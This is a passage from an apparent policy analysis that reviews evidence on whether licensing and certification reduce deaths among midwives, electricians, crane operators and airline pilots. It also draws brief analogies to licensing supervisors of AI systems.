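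Other researchers have since linked the same laws to better health decades later. *Safer births, stronger lives* (2025), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that people born after the laws lived 0.6 months longer on average. *Womb to wisdom*, by Noghanibehambari, Bagheri and colleagues, found less disability, more education and higher incomes. These results add less evidence than they seem to because they rely on the same states and dates, so anything else that improved in those states would affect them too. Such broad gains somewhat strengthen the suspicion that other improvements played a part.

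### Why a small amount of training could do so much

Many midwives had no formal training, and before these laws nobody regulated them. Basic training helps people who have had none more than extra training helps people who have already had a lot. The midwives' training also addressed a known cause of death. Childbed fever, a bacterial infection that attendants carried to mothers on their hands and clothes, caused about half of all maternal deaths at the turn of the century. An official in South Carolina described the training there as mostly "what not to do", plus simple rules of cleanliness.

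The attendant also had sole charge of the birth, so a change in that person's habits directly affected outcomes. About one in 150 births killed the mother, which gave researchers enough deaths to detect a modest improvement.

Deaths from childbed fever fell by about 8 percent, and deaths from other complications fell by nearly as much, so hygiene cannot be the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues infer that licensed midwives had learned to recognise trouble and send for a doctor in time. It is also possible that some unmeasured improvement was helping all mothers.

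Midwifery licensing today operates in a very different system. The economist Kiser studied states that began licensing midwives without nursing degrees between 1989 and 2021. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent because the licence gave mothers a new option, and Kiser found little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed.

Licensing people who supervise AI systems would be more like licensing midwives if examiners could name a few habits, comparable to handwashing, that prevent most accidents. They could not name such habits for a system whose failures nobody has catalogued yet.

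### Exempting people who already do the job

Some states exempted midwives who had practised for a set number of years before the law. Lawmakers and professional bodies often make this concession. American medical boards, for example, exempted many older physicians when they introduced repeat examinations. The exemption keeps experienced people in work and reduces opposition, but it also makes a licence look less effective than it is.

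Suppose a licence cuts accidents by 20 percent among the people who have to earn it, but 70 percent of the workforce is exempt. Total accidents fall by only 6 percent in the first year. Once retirements have brought the exempt share down to 40 percent, the fall is 12 percent, though the licence hasn't changed. A researcher who stops after a year or two would see only a small effect and might fail to detect it.

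This may partly explain why the midwifery laws seemed to work better after five years. Enforcement may also have improved with time, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Records of who was exempt would help, because exempt workers should show little change if the licence caused the improvement.

### Electricians

*Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) applied the same approach to electricians, with much less encouraging results. The study used confidential federal records of injuries and deaths from 1992 to 2007, when the number of states with a statewide licence rose from 38 to 45. It found no systematic effect of licensing on how often electricians were hurt, how long they stayed off work or how many died.

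The study had little chance of finding an effect. Four of the seven states that switched to state licensing already had local licences. Only Louisiana, Massachusetts and Tennessee went from no licence to a state one, and Massachusetts did so in the last year of the data. The main estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from 2.6 fewer to 0.9 more a year per 10,000 electricians.

Its outcomes are also poor measures of the licence's effect. Overexertion from lifting and falls from ladders were the most common causes of injury, and an exam on wiring rules would prevent neither. Deaths are a better measure, because more than half involved contact with electricity. But the records cover only electricians, and a licence is also meant to protect the people who live with the wiring.

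In one result, each additional licensing requirement came with more reported injuries, about one more a year per 100 electricians. Kleiner and Park suggest that licensing leads to more paperwork and so to more reporting of minor injuries. A licence that required AI operators to report errors could also increase the number of reports, and a regulator who counted them would then conclude that the licence had increased errors.

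Practical exams were associated with fewer injuries but more deaths, although the article describes the result for deaths as the expected one. Neither figure is good evidence of the exams' effect, because the only states listed with a practical exam, Alabama and Arizona, had it throughout, so there was no change in the law to study.

Strict licensing may hurt the public. *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (Carroll and Gaston, 1981) found more electrocutions where electrician licensing was stricter, according to *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, a short article by Stokes from a free-market think tank. Stokes argues that licensing raises prices, so people do their own wiring. That is plausible, but something other than licensing could explain the difference between places. Rural areas, for instance, may have both fewer electricians and more exposed power lines.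 Kleiner and Park's data could not detect this kind of harm because they do not include homeowners' deaths.

### The wider argument over licensing

Neither occupation is typical of the research on licensing, which mostly concerns wages, prices and service quality. A 2015 White House review, which Furman's testimony drew on, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. The John Locke Foundation, a free-market group, cites this count and notes that the fields included teaching, dentistry and floristry. Most of the 12 studies measured service quality rather than accidents, so the count does not settle whether licensing improves safety.

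Critics of licensing have a strong case. Few studies find that it improves services, but most find that it affects wages, employment and prices, according to a Brookings policy brief (2015). Kleiner and Park found that local licences raised electricians' pay by about 12 percent with no clear gain in safety. People already in a trade therefore have a reason to want tough entry rules whether or not the rules protect anyone. The Mercatus Center, whose researchers favour less regulation, adds that licensing shuts out poorer workers in particular.

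Licensing requirements are often hard to explain by how dangerous the work is. Furman pointed out that a security guard needed three years of preparation to get a licence in Michigan, but 11 days or less in most of the country.

Defenders of licensing can reply that most of this research compares strict licences with looser ones. For example, a classic study of Air Force recruits found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth, but all the states compared had licensed dentists, so the study offers little evidence about letting anyone practise dentistry. Anderson and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that their own result concerns the move from no regulation to some. They also found no sign that licensing reduced the number of professional midwives, although they had no count of the untrained women who helped at births.

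Both sides could be right if the first requirements prevent most of the harm and later ones mainly raise prices. The midwifery results give this some support, since even the loosest licences seem to have saved lives, but the larger estimate for schooling is a reason for doubt. A licence for supervisors of AI systems would add little if it repeated a good company course, but might do more at companies that have no course.

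## Crane operators: a national certification rule

In 2010 the United States adopted a national rule requiring construction crane operators to pass written and practical tests. The rule covered every state, so researchers cannot easily use difference-in-differences, and most have compared the years before it with the years after. Construction deaths involving cranes roughly halved, but they had already been falling for years, and the most detailed study found no clear break when the rule came in.

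### What the rule required

Before the rule, construction firms only had to use crane operators "qualified by training or experience". People kept dying in crane accidents, and in 2003 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, brought together crane makers, builders, unions and insurers to draft a stricter rule. The group concluded that crane safety would not improve much unless independent bodies tested operators.

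OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2010) turned an earlier draft rule into law. Most employers could either use operators who had passed an accredited organisation's exams or test their own operators under an independent auditor. Where a state or city already ran a suitable licensing programme, operators needed the local licence. Operators cannot legally work without one of these credentials, so the certificate is in effect a licence.

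Most of the rule took effect in November 2010, but OSHA moved the certification deadline from 2014 to 2017 and then to November 2018. One dispute was whether a certificate had to state the lifting capacity of the cranes it covered. Most existing certificates did not, and OSHA (2017) acknowledged that many employers may have delayed testing until it settled the question. The final version, OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), dropped the capacity requirement and affected about 117,000 operators. It also made permanent the employer's duty to evaluate operators on the equipment they would use.

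Employers generally wanted to keep that duty. Some called the certificate a "learner's permit", and no company that OSHA interviewed would let someone run a crane with only a certificate. Employers said the practical test involved no real loads or typical site conditions. The crane operators' union listed skills that the test left out, such as working near power lines, judging the wind and lifting loads the operator cannot see. In New South Wales, which already licenses operators, SafeWork NSW's *Crane safety in construction technical report* still found that human error often caused incidents, and identified weaknesses in the licensing system.

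A certificate for one type of crane may not prepare someone for every model of that type. OSHA pointed to a collapse that killed four people. The operator was certified for that type of crane but was used to quite different controls. OSHA also quoted a study of 30 years of crane accidents, in which an engineering firm argued that employers should test people on specific models because examiners could never keep up with new models.

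### Deaths halved, but they were already falling

The National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, released in August 2026, used federal records of construction deaths involving cranes from 1997 to 2024. Figures for 2019 and 2022 were unavailable. Deaths averaged about 36 a year up to 2010 and 17.4 a year afterwards. The rate per 100,000 construction workers also halved, from 0.53 to 0.26, so a smaller workforce does not explain the drop.

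Annual deaths were generally lower after the rule than before it, but a simple before-and-after test can't show that the rule was the cause, because any steady decline would produce the same pattern with or without a rule. The Council used the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every year before the rule with every year after it and counts how often the later year had more deaths. With 14 years before and 12 after, there are 168 pairs, and the later year had more deaths in only 7.5 of them (a tie counts as half). If deaths had only varied by chance around a constant level, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

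An interrupted time series can tell a steady decline from a sudden one. The researcher estimates the trend before the rule, extends it into the years after, and checks whether deaths depart from it. A common version is this regression:

ln(deaths) = a + b × (years since 1997) + c × (after) + d × (after) × (years since 2011)

Here "after" is 0 up to 2010 and 1 from 2011. The coefficient a is the starting level, and b is the trend before the rule. The level term, c, measures any sudden change when the rule begins, and the slope term, d, measures whether deaths then fall faster or slower than before. Because the equation uses logarithms, a c of −0.2 would mean about 18 percent fewer deaths straight away. A simple before-and-after comparison leaves out b and d, so its estimate of c includes the whole decline.

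The Council estimated the trend at −0.040, or about 4 percent fewer deaths each year (p = 0.015). It found no statistically significant change in level in 2010, when OSHA issued the rule, or in 2018, when the certification requirement took effect. The table shows how many deaths a steady 4 percent annual decline alone would have produced, starting from the actual average for 1997 to 2010.

| Years | Actual deaths per year | Deaths per year from the trend alone |
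|---|---|---|
| 1997–2010 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 2011–2018 | 18.4 | 22.8 |
| 2019–2024 (four years of data) | 15.5 | 16.8 |

The trend alone would have cut average deaths by about 42 percent after 2010, compared with the actual 51 percent. Certification does not explain the remaining gap well, because the gap is larger in 2011–2018, before the federal deadline, than afterward. The building slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis may explain part of it. Measuring deaths per construction worker only partly adjusts for the slump, since most construction workers never go near a crane. Hours of crane use would be a better measure of exposure.

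### How the study could have missed a benefit

The lack of a significant break is only weak evidence that the rule did nothing. When deaths average 17 a year, chance typically moves the count by about four. A rough calculation from the Council's averages suggests that the rule would have had to cut deaths immediately by about a third for this kind of regression to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This assumes that deaths varied around the trend only by chance. They probably varied more than that, so the cut would have had to be even larger.

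OSHA expected a smaller drop, forecasting that the whole rule would prevent 22 of 89 deaths a year, or about a quarter. The regression would have had about a 50% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The test for 2018 is even weaker because only four years of data follow that year, including 2020, when the pandemic disrupted construction.

OSHA's figure of 89 deaths a year is far above the Council's because the two counted differently. McCann and Gittleman's *Crane-Related Deaths in Construction and Recommendations for Their Prevention* shows how much the counting method can change the total. Their research centre, which is affiliated with the building unions, first counted 323 crane-related construction deaths for 1992 to 2006. The total rose to 632 when they also searched the written descriptions of accidents for the word "crane".

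Certification had also begun long before the mandate. The National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO) launched its exams in 1996, and contractors and insurers encouraged people to take them. One insurer told OSHA that it gave a 10 percent discount to firms with certified operators. According to McCann and Gittleman, 15 states required crane operators to have a certificate or licence by 2008.

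If these earlier certificates prevented deaths, their effect is part of the 4 percent annual decline, which the regression treats as bound to happen anyway. The Council makes this fair point in defence of certification. However, national totals cannot confirm that the certificates prevented deaths, because better machines and better site management would produce the same decline.

Comparing the 15 states with the other 35 could help separate the effect of certification from that of the rule's other provisions. The federal mandate changed relatively little for operators in the 15 states, but much of the rest of the rule was new to them too. If deaths after 2018 fell further below trend in the other 35 states, that would suggest certification made the difference. Because there are so few deaths a year, researchers would probably need to include injuries.

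### Power lines, riggers and other causes of death

Operator testing and qualification made up only about a third of the rule's estimated annual cost of $154 million. Power-line precautions made up a larger share, and the rest was for inspections, ground conditions and crane assembly. These other provisions applied from 2010, so a drop in deaths in 2011 would mostly reflect them. They could plausibly have saved many lives, since 157 of the 632 deaths in McCann and Gittleman's count were electrocutions by overhead power lines. About half of the workers electrocuted were on foot, touching or guiding the load or its cables.

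Cho, Boafo and colleagues (2017), in *Impact analysis of the new OSHA cranes and derricks regulations*, found no significant relationship between the rule and the frequency of accidents. But they compared 2002–2010 with only 2011 and 2012, years before the federal certification deadline, so their result provides very little evidence about the effect of certification.

Their method may also have missed a general improvement. *Appraisal of crane safety preparedness* (Boafo, 2014), a master's thesis covering the same years, sorted accidents by cause and used a chi-square test to compare the numbers under the old and new rules. This test detects changes in the mix of causes. If the rule had halved every type of accident, the mix would have stayed the same and the test would have shown no change.

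Operators were only 29 percent of the 405 people who died in crane accidents across all industries between 2015 and 2024. In McCann and Gittleman's construction data, they were 62 of the 632 people killed. Most of the others were working near the crane or its load. A more skilled operator could protect them too, so a study has to count everyone who was hurt.

Riggers attach the load and signalpersons direct the operator, and federal law does not require either to be certified. Counting everyone therefore includes deaths that an operator's exam will rarely prevent, such as those caused by a badly attached load. The more of these deaths the data include, the smaller any effect of operator certification will look.

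### The earlier claims from Ontario and California

Supporters of the federal rule relied heavily on a study from Ontario, where training and certification became mandatory in 1979. According to ENR's *Gutsy Builder Took A ‘Quantum Leap’*, a construction trade article, the belief that operator exams reduce accidents rests largely on this study. The National Safety Council cites the study as showing that deaths fell by nearly 81 percent, but the figures OSHA published show a smaller drop.

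| Ontario | Crane and rigging deaths | Deaths per year | Share of all construction deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | 85 | 8.5 | 19.8% |
| 1979–2002 | 51 | 2.1 | 9.6% |
| 1991–2002 only | 9 | 0.75 | 4.1% |

Crane deaths fell 75 percent, from 8.5 a year to 2.1. Other construction work in Ontario was also getting safer. Based on the shares in the table, deaths from all other causes fell by about 42 percent, from roughly 34 a year to 20. If crane deaths had fallen by the same percentage, there would have been about five a year after 1978. The actual number was less than half that, so licensing may well have helped.

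The timing is less convincing evidence for the licence, because much of the fall in deaths came when it was already in place. Crane deaths averaged 3.5 a year from 1979 to 1990 and 0.75 a year from 1991 to 2002, a drop of nearly four-fifths. The share of operators trained under the new system was presumably growing, which might explain some of this drop, but better cranes might also explain some of it. The figure for 1969–1978 is a ten-year total, so it doesn't show whether deaths were already falling before 1979.

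As well as passing an exam, candidates in Ontario had to complete an apprenticeship or prove that they had enough experience, so the result is not good evidence for the effect of a test alone. When a building industry representative objected to the study, OSHA conceded that it had not been peer reviewed but called it the "best available statistical data".

California began requiring certification in June 2005. NCCCO (2008) published the state regulator's figures for the three years on either side of that date.

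| Type of accident | Fatal accidents before | Fatal accidents after | Injury cases before | Injury cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a power line | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Load struck someone | 4 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Crane overturned | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 30 | 13 |

Fatal accidents fell from 10 to 2. If nothing had changed between the two periods, each of the 12 accidents would have been equally likely to happen in either one. Under that assumption, an exact binomial test gives a probability of about 0.04 for a split at least this uneven in either direction, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

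California's drop in fatal accidents would no longer be statistically significant after small allowances for other changes. It would be enough to assume that fatal accidents were already falling by 4 percent a year, as crane deaths in construction were nationally, and that cranes did 10 percent less work in the later period, which ran into the housing slump. The drop in injuries is harder to attribute to chance, but the slump could have contributed to it too.

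After California's certification deadline, injuries from overturned cranes rose from five to six, and fatal accidents stayed at one. Certification should help prevent these accidents, because overloading can tip a crane over and the exams cover the charts that show how much a crane can lift. But the numbers are too small to prove that certification failed. Some operators had also earned their certificates before the deadline, so the before-and-after difference would understate any benefit.

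### The certifier's stake and the survey

The NCCCO Foundation, a charity linked to the certifier, paid for the 2026 study. The certifier benefits when the law requires exams like its own. The time-series result is more credible because it did not help the funder.

The publicity was more favourable than the study's result. The National Safety Council's press release, *NSC, NCCCO Foundation Release Report on Role of Certification in Crane Safety* (2026), highlighted a survey of crane workers but did not mention that the study found no significant break in deaths. EHS Today went further with the headline *Certification Improves Crane Safety*, which the death records do not support.

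The survey drew largely on people who already held certificates. The organisers sent it to about 42,500 certificate holders and advertised it through safety networks and LinkedIn, but the final sample had only 376 people. Even if all of them came from the mailing list, the response rate was below 1 percent. Of those who answered, 91 percent said working with certified people made sites safer. The same share said certification improved career prospects, which gives certificate holders a reason to think well of it.

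Among respondents who had worked with cranes before November 2018, 63 percent thought incidents had become less common since certification became mandatory. They may be right, but someone on a building site can't tell whether the rule caused the decline or the older trend continued.

Many operators also reported more confidence after certification, and 74 percent felt better able to identify hazards. This could reflect real learning, although the coached motorcyclists in Victoria also became more confident and still crashed as often as the others.

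### How certification compares with safer machines

A regulator with a limited budget might prevent more accidents by changing the machine than by testing its operator. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a Campbell systematic review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls, such as guards and barriers, reduced injuries more than other approaches. They worked best when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them.

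Safety training did little on its own, although the reviewers did not conclude that it is unnecessary. Legislation had modest effects, and enforcement had smaller but more consistent ones. Because laws reach so many workers, even modest effects could prevent many injuries.

The National Safety Council cites the review to say there is little evidence that certification alone reduces injuries. But the review groups "certification systems" with audits, and these systems apply to organisations rather than individual operators. The reviewers last searched for studies on July 9, 2015, more than three years before the federal certification requirement took effect. The review therefore supports making machines safer, but it does not show whether operator exams work.

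In 2004 a trainee extended a crane's boom until the 285-pound ball on one of its cables hit the tip. The ball broke off and killed the trainee. OSHA used this accident, among others, to justify its 2010 rule, which requires newer hydraulic cranes to have a device that automatically stops the ball from hitting the tip. Training might teach an operator to watch for the danger, but the device also protects people when the operator is new, tired or distracted. Engineers can only build such devices for hazards they have foreseen, so a crane still needs a competent operator.

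## Airline pilots: the 1,500-hour rule

US airlines could once hire first officers (co-pilots) with as little as 250 hours of flying experience. Since August 2013, most new first officers have needed 1,500 hours and the highest grade of pilot certificate. No published study appears to link the rule to fewer accidents. Far fewer people have died in US airline accidents since 2013 than in the 1990s, and the pilots' union credits the rule, but deaths had dropped before it took effect.

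### What Congress required after the Colgan crash

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The plane had been flying too slowly, and when the control column shook to warn the crew, the captain pulled it back instead of pushing it forward.

The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes many other problems with that flight. Both pilots were short of sleep, and they were deep in conversation at a stage when the rules allowed only talk about flying. The captain had a history of failed flight tests, and Colgan had largely overlooked his poor results in its own training.

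Inexperience was a less obvious cause. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* (Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues) lists 3,379 flight hours for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer. But on the cockpit recording, the captain said Colgan had hired him with about 625 hours. The Air Current suggests that this remark may explain why the crash led Congress to bar low-hour pilots.

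In 2010 Congress required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013. Captains already needed one. A candidate normally has to be 23, have 1,500 flight hours and pass a written exam and a flight test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set lower minimums for some first officers: 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for people with a bachelor's degree in aviation and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree.

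The 1,500-hour minimum came from Congress. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, made 25 new recommendations after the Colgan accident, and none concerned total flight time. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the cost of the certificate requirement at $6.4 billion and listed its benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The exam and flight test made up only about $30 million of that cost. Nearly all the rest came from the 1,500 hours, before savings of about $2.3 billion from the lower minimums and a lower age limit.

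The FAA reviewed 31 airline accidents from 2001 to 2010 that its full set of changes, including new training, might have prevented. Critics pointed out that only seven involved a first officer with under 1,500 hours, and the FAA traced those seven to problems the new training addressed. Even if the certificate requirement received all the credit for preventing such accidents, its benefit would be just $16 million.

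The agency identified three accidents that it thought the changes were most likely to have prevented. In each, neither pilot had the experience that the new rules require for their seat, and the agency's analysts concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome.

### The union's 99.8 percent

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argues that nobody should learn the job with passengers on board. Perkinson (2026) sets out the union's case in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, reporting that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 percent from 2010 to 2024. Perkinson acknowledges two accidents in 2025 but concludes that "the 1,500-hour rule has saved lives".

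The improvement is real, but the percentage is based on very few deaths, since a fall of 99.8 percent from 1,100 leaves about two. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, according to NTD's *FAA Mandates Airlines to Affirm Merit Hiring for Pilots*. It was the deadliest US crash since November 2001. Including it brings the total since 2010 to about 69, or 4.3 a year, which is still 92 percent below the 55 a year before the law.

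A collision with a helicopter is poor evidence against the rule, since more flight hours might not have helped the airline crew avoid it. It does show that deaths are a bad measure for this comparison, because people on the same plane tend to live or die together and one accident can greatly change the total. Counting accidents is better, but accidents are rare. Boss and colleagues found only 50 serious enough for a major investigation between 1991 and 2010, in more than 139 million departures.

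A bigger problem is that the union counts from 2010, when Congress passed the law, although airlines did not have to comply until August 2013. More than three of the 15 good years therefore came before the rule applied, though some airlines may have raised their hiring standards early. The record was also improving before the law passed. Of the 50 major accidents, 31 happened from 1991 to 2000 and 19 in the following decade. In 16 of the 50, investigators did not cite the pilots' performance, and a more experienced first officer would probably have made little difference.

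Other reforms came in at about the same time. The 2010 law led to a database of pilots' training records and to airline plans for managing fatigue. New limits on duty hours followed in December 2011, as ISHN's *In wake of plane crash, FAA sets new pilot qualification standards* notes. In November 2013, FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, which the Colgan crew had failed to do. National accident totals cannot separate the effect of the 1,500 hours from the effects of these changes, or from those of the exam and flight test that come with the same certificate.

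### Regression to the mean

Perkinson names four crashes that led to the law: two within five days in October 2004, one in 2006 and the Colgan crash in 2009. When lawmakers act after a cluster like this, accidents will probably fall afterwards even if the law has no effect, because of regression to the mean. A run of crashes usually reflects some bad luck as well as the underlying risk, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

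Suppose a country's airlines average two fatal crashes every five years, and the risk never changes. By chance alone, about one five-year period in seven will have four or more. Suppose lawmakers pass a useless law only after such a period. These periods average 4.5 crashes, and the periods that follow average the usual two, so the law appears to cut crashes by more than half.

This affects the union's comparison less because its baseline covers 20 years rather than only the years of the cluster. Comparing the five years before the Colgan crash with the five years after it would be much more misleading. Any regulator who introduces a licence for robotaxi supervisors after a bad year will face the same problem.

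### Airlines abroad

Accident trends at foreign airlines could show how much safer flying was becoming without the American rule. Many countries let pilots fly for airlines with a multi-crew licence, which trains them for airline cockpits from the start and requires demonstrated skills instead of a large number of flight hours. Supporters told the FAA in 2012 that such training had worked well abroad, but the agency replied in its 2013 rule that there was too little data to judge. If fatal accidents fell as fast in those countries as in the United States, the 1,500-hour requirement would deserve little credit for the American decline. No published study appears to have made that comparison.

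*Competitive Impact of the 1,500-Hour Rule on U.S. Airlines* (Markiewicz, 2026) used Canadian and Mexican airlines as a comparison group, but it measured the number of seats offered rather than accidents. On cross-border routes between 2012 and 2014, US regional airlines cut their seats by 19 percent relative to foreign regional airlines. If they made similar cuts on domestic routes, some travellers may have driven instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying, and airline statistics would not include any resulting road deaths.

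### Accidents and ordinary flights

Only the study by Boss and colleagues uses accidents as its outcome. Of the 50 first officers in the major accidents it covered, two had under 1,500 hours, and investigators blamed neither of those crashes on the pilots. Boss and colleagues took this as evidence against the hours requirement.

The study by Boss and colleagues is very weak evidence. They call their method case-control, but they compared accidents that investigators attributed partly to the pilots with other accidents. To estimate risk, they also needed to know how many low-hour first officers were flying without accidents. Two of the 50 accidents, or 4 percent, involved low-hour first officers. If these pilots flew 4 percent of all flights, they were as safe as everyone else. If they flew 1 percent, they had about four times their share of accidents. Boss and colleagues did not know the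 percentage, although they thought it highly likely that airlines employed very few such pilots.

They also reported that the difference in blame between low-hour and high-hour first officers was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the test they used is unreliable when a group has only two people. An exact calculation gives about a 10 percent chance that both low-hour pilots would be in the 16 accidents not blamed on pilots if hours made no difference.

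Another of their results could support the law. First officers without the airline transport certificate were involved in three of the 31 accidents in the first decade and nine of the 19 in the second. But airlines may have employed more such first officers in the second decade, and without the employment figures this result is also inconclusive.

*A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes a study in which Todd and Thomas of the University of South Australia compared how pilots performed on ordinary flights. Trained observers sat in the cockpit on 287 short flights by one Australian airline. They checked whether each approach met standard criteria, such as the right speed and flight path, and rated how well the crew worked together. About 17 percent of the first officers had 1,500 hours or fewer.

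Low-hour first officers flew their approaches as well as other first officers, but they left the autopilot on longer, switching it off at an average height of 655 feet compared with 1,168. Crews that paired a low-hour first officer with a high-hour captain scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking, though the difference may have been due to chance. It would be worth following up, because supervising an automated system is mostly monitoring.

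Little went wrong on these flights, so the study does not show how low-hour pilots would cope with an emergency like the one on the Colgan flight. The crews also knew someone was watching them, and captains may have given the harder flights to the more experienced pilot.

### How new pilots did in training

Several studies used training results as their outcome. *The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling* (Shane, 2015) compared 232 pilots who joined one regional airline before the rule with 184 who joined after it. Some of the later group were still in training, so the totals in the table vary.

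| Result in initial training | Joined 2005–2008 | Joined 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours on joining | 1,654 | 3,095 |
| Needed extra training | 21 of 232 (9%) | 56 of 172 (33%) |
| – those with 1,500 hours or more | 8 of 103 (8%) | 53 of 151 (35%) |
| – those with fewer than 1,500 hours | 13 of 129 (10%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Did not complete training | 9 of 232 (4%) | 15 of 155 (10%) |

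The later recruits had almost twice the experience and did much worse. The extra hours probably did not cause this, because before the rule, pilots with over 1,500 hours needed extra training about as often as those with fewer. Either the airline was hiring a different kind of experienced pilot or its training had become harder. Shane did not collect data on education or previous flying jobs, which might have helped to explain the change.

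There is some evidence that pilots recruited after the rule differed from earlier recruits. Smith, Bjerke and colleagues (2016), in *Pilot Source Study 2015*, examined 6,734 pilots who joined regional airlines after the rule took effect. Only 51 percent had an aviation degree, down from 66 percent before the law, and most had graduated more than five years earlier. The share with over 3,000 flight hours had risen from 9 to 31 percent. Some of these pilots may have been returning to flying after years away.

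*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) later covered 9,776 pilots at five regional airlines. Of those who finished or left training, 89 percent completed it. The completion rate was 95.7 percent for pilots with 750 to 999 flight hours and 94.0 percent for those with 1,000 to 1,500.

A selection effect weakens this evidence against the rule. These airlines hired under the new law, so pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours generally needed military training or an aviation degree. They were also younger and had more often just left the classroom. Their results don't show how someone with 300 hours and no degree would have done. Two earlier rounds of the study covered pilots hired before the rule and gave conflicting results. In one, those with 501 to 1,000 hours needed the least extra training, but in the other they needed more than average. The organisation behind the 2018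 study also accredits university flight programmes, so it has an interest in showing that their graduates do well.

Training results are a doubtful proxy for accidents. Pilots who fail an airline's training course never fly its passengers, so a higher failure rate may raise the airline's costs without making its flights more dangerous.

### What 1,500 hours can measure

Flight hours are easy to count, and nobody can cram for them. They also expose a pilot to more situations than an examiner could fit into a flight test, and give people who are unsuited to the work time to drop out. But their value depends greatly on what the pilot was doing. Only 75 of the 1,500 hours must be flown on instruments. Many pilots fill the rest by teaching beginners in small planes, which does little to prepare them for working in a two-person crew with a lot of automation.

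Minutes before the crash, as ice formed on the windshield, the Colgan first officer remarked on how little icing she had seen in the 1,600 hours she said she had flown before joining the airline. A requirement to practise in icing conditions would have addressed that gap directly. Hours could also be a misleading measure of experience for robotaxi supervisors, who might log 1,500 without ever facing an emergency.

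The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out in *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* that the 1,500-hour minimum would not have excluded any of the six pilots in the Corporate Airlines, Comair and Colgan crashes, three of the four that led to the law. That weakens the case Congress made for the rule, though more experienced pilots could still prevent other kinds of accident.

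Airlines have tried to replace some of the hours with training. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, as military pilots can, and the FAA refused. Bryan Bedford, who then ran Republic, now heads the FAA and told senators in December 2025 that he supports the rule alongside structured training. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, Congress ordered the FAA in 2024 to set up an enhanced training programme with a national curriculum. If airlines adopt the programme at different times, researchers could compare how their new pilots handle simulated emergencies, because accidents are so rare that collecting enough of them would take a very long time.

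### Pilots who can afford to say no

The Air Current argues that the rule improves safety by making first officers harder to replace. When airlines could replace them easily, a pilot who refused an unsafe flight took a serious risk. This argument does not depend on experienced pilots flying better. The first officer on the Colgan flight that crashed told the captain that she had earned less than $16,000 in her first year. She was ill that night, but calling in sick would have meant paying for a hotel. Another Colgan pilot described reporting fatigue after several 16-hour days, and said managers then suggested falsifying the duty records to complete one more flight.

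By making qualified pilots scarce, the rule may have given them the pay and bargaining power to resist this kind of pressure. Pay has risen since the rule took effect in 2013, but most of the increase came during the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, so the rule can be only part of the reason. The GAO reports that the average rate for a first-year first officer at a regional airline rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024.

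The argument is plausible, but The Air Current gives no figures on whether pilots now refuse more flights or call in sick more readily. It also notes that money spent on pilots' pay is not available for maintenance or newer aircraft, and that young pilots still have to build up hours somewhere, often with small charter and commuter operators that get less public attention. The union also has a financial interest here, since its members earn more when pilots are scarce.

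If this is how the rule works, any other barrier that kept pilots scarce would have the same effect as requiring 1,500 hours. Congress could also protect pilots from pressure more directly, by requiring paid sick leave or banning airlines from punishing anyone who reports fatigue.

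## Private pilots: flying without a full medical certificate

In 2017 the United States began allowing many private pilots, who are not paid to fly, to replace the aviation medical certificate with an examination by an ordinary physician and an online course. If the certificate was preventing accidents, pilots without it should have more of them. A large federal study found that pilots without the certificate had about 30 percent more accidents per person than those with it, but almost the same number per hour flown.

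The medical certificate covers health, not skill, and pilots on the new scheme must still pass the usual flight tests. This evidence is therefore about screening out medically unfit pilots, and we can learn little from it about whether testing skill prevents accidents.

### What BasicMed changed

A private pilot normally needs at least a third-class medical certificate, the lowest of three grades. A doctor chosen by the FAA examines the pilot and can refer doubtful cases to the agency. The certificate lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for older ones.

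Congress ordered an alternative called BasicMed, which took effect on May 1, 2017. Under the FAA's rule in the Federal Register (2017), a pilot needed a driving licence, an examination by any state-licensed physician every four years and an online medical course every two years. The pilot must also have held an FAA medical certificate at some point after July 15, 2006. The FAA excluded anyone whose latest application for a medical certificate it had denied. BasicMed pilots could fly only small aircraft with up to six seats, below 18,000 feet and not for pay.

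Everyone on BasicMed had therefore met the FAA's medical requirements at least once. Studies of the scheme compare regular FAA examinations with lighter ones, so they cannot show what would happen if nobody checked pilots' health.

### One set of accidents and three accident rates

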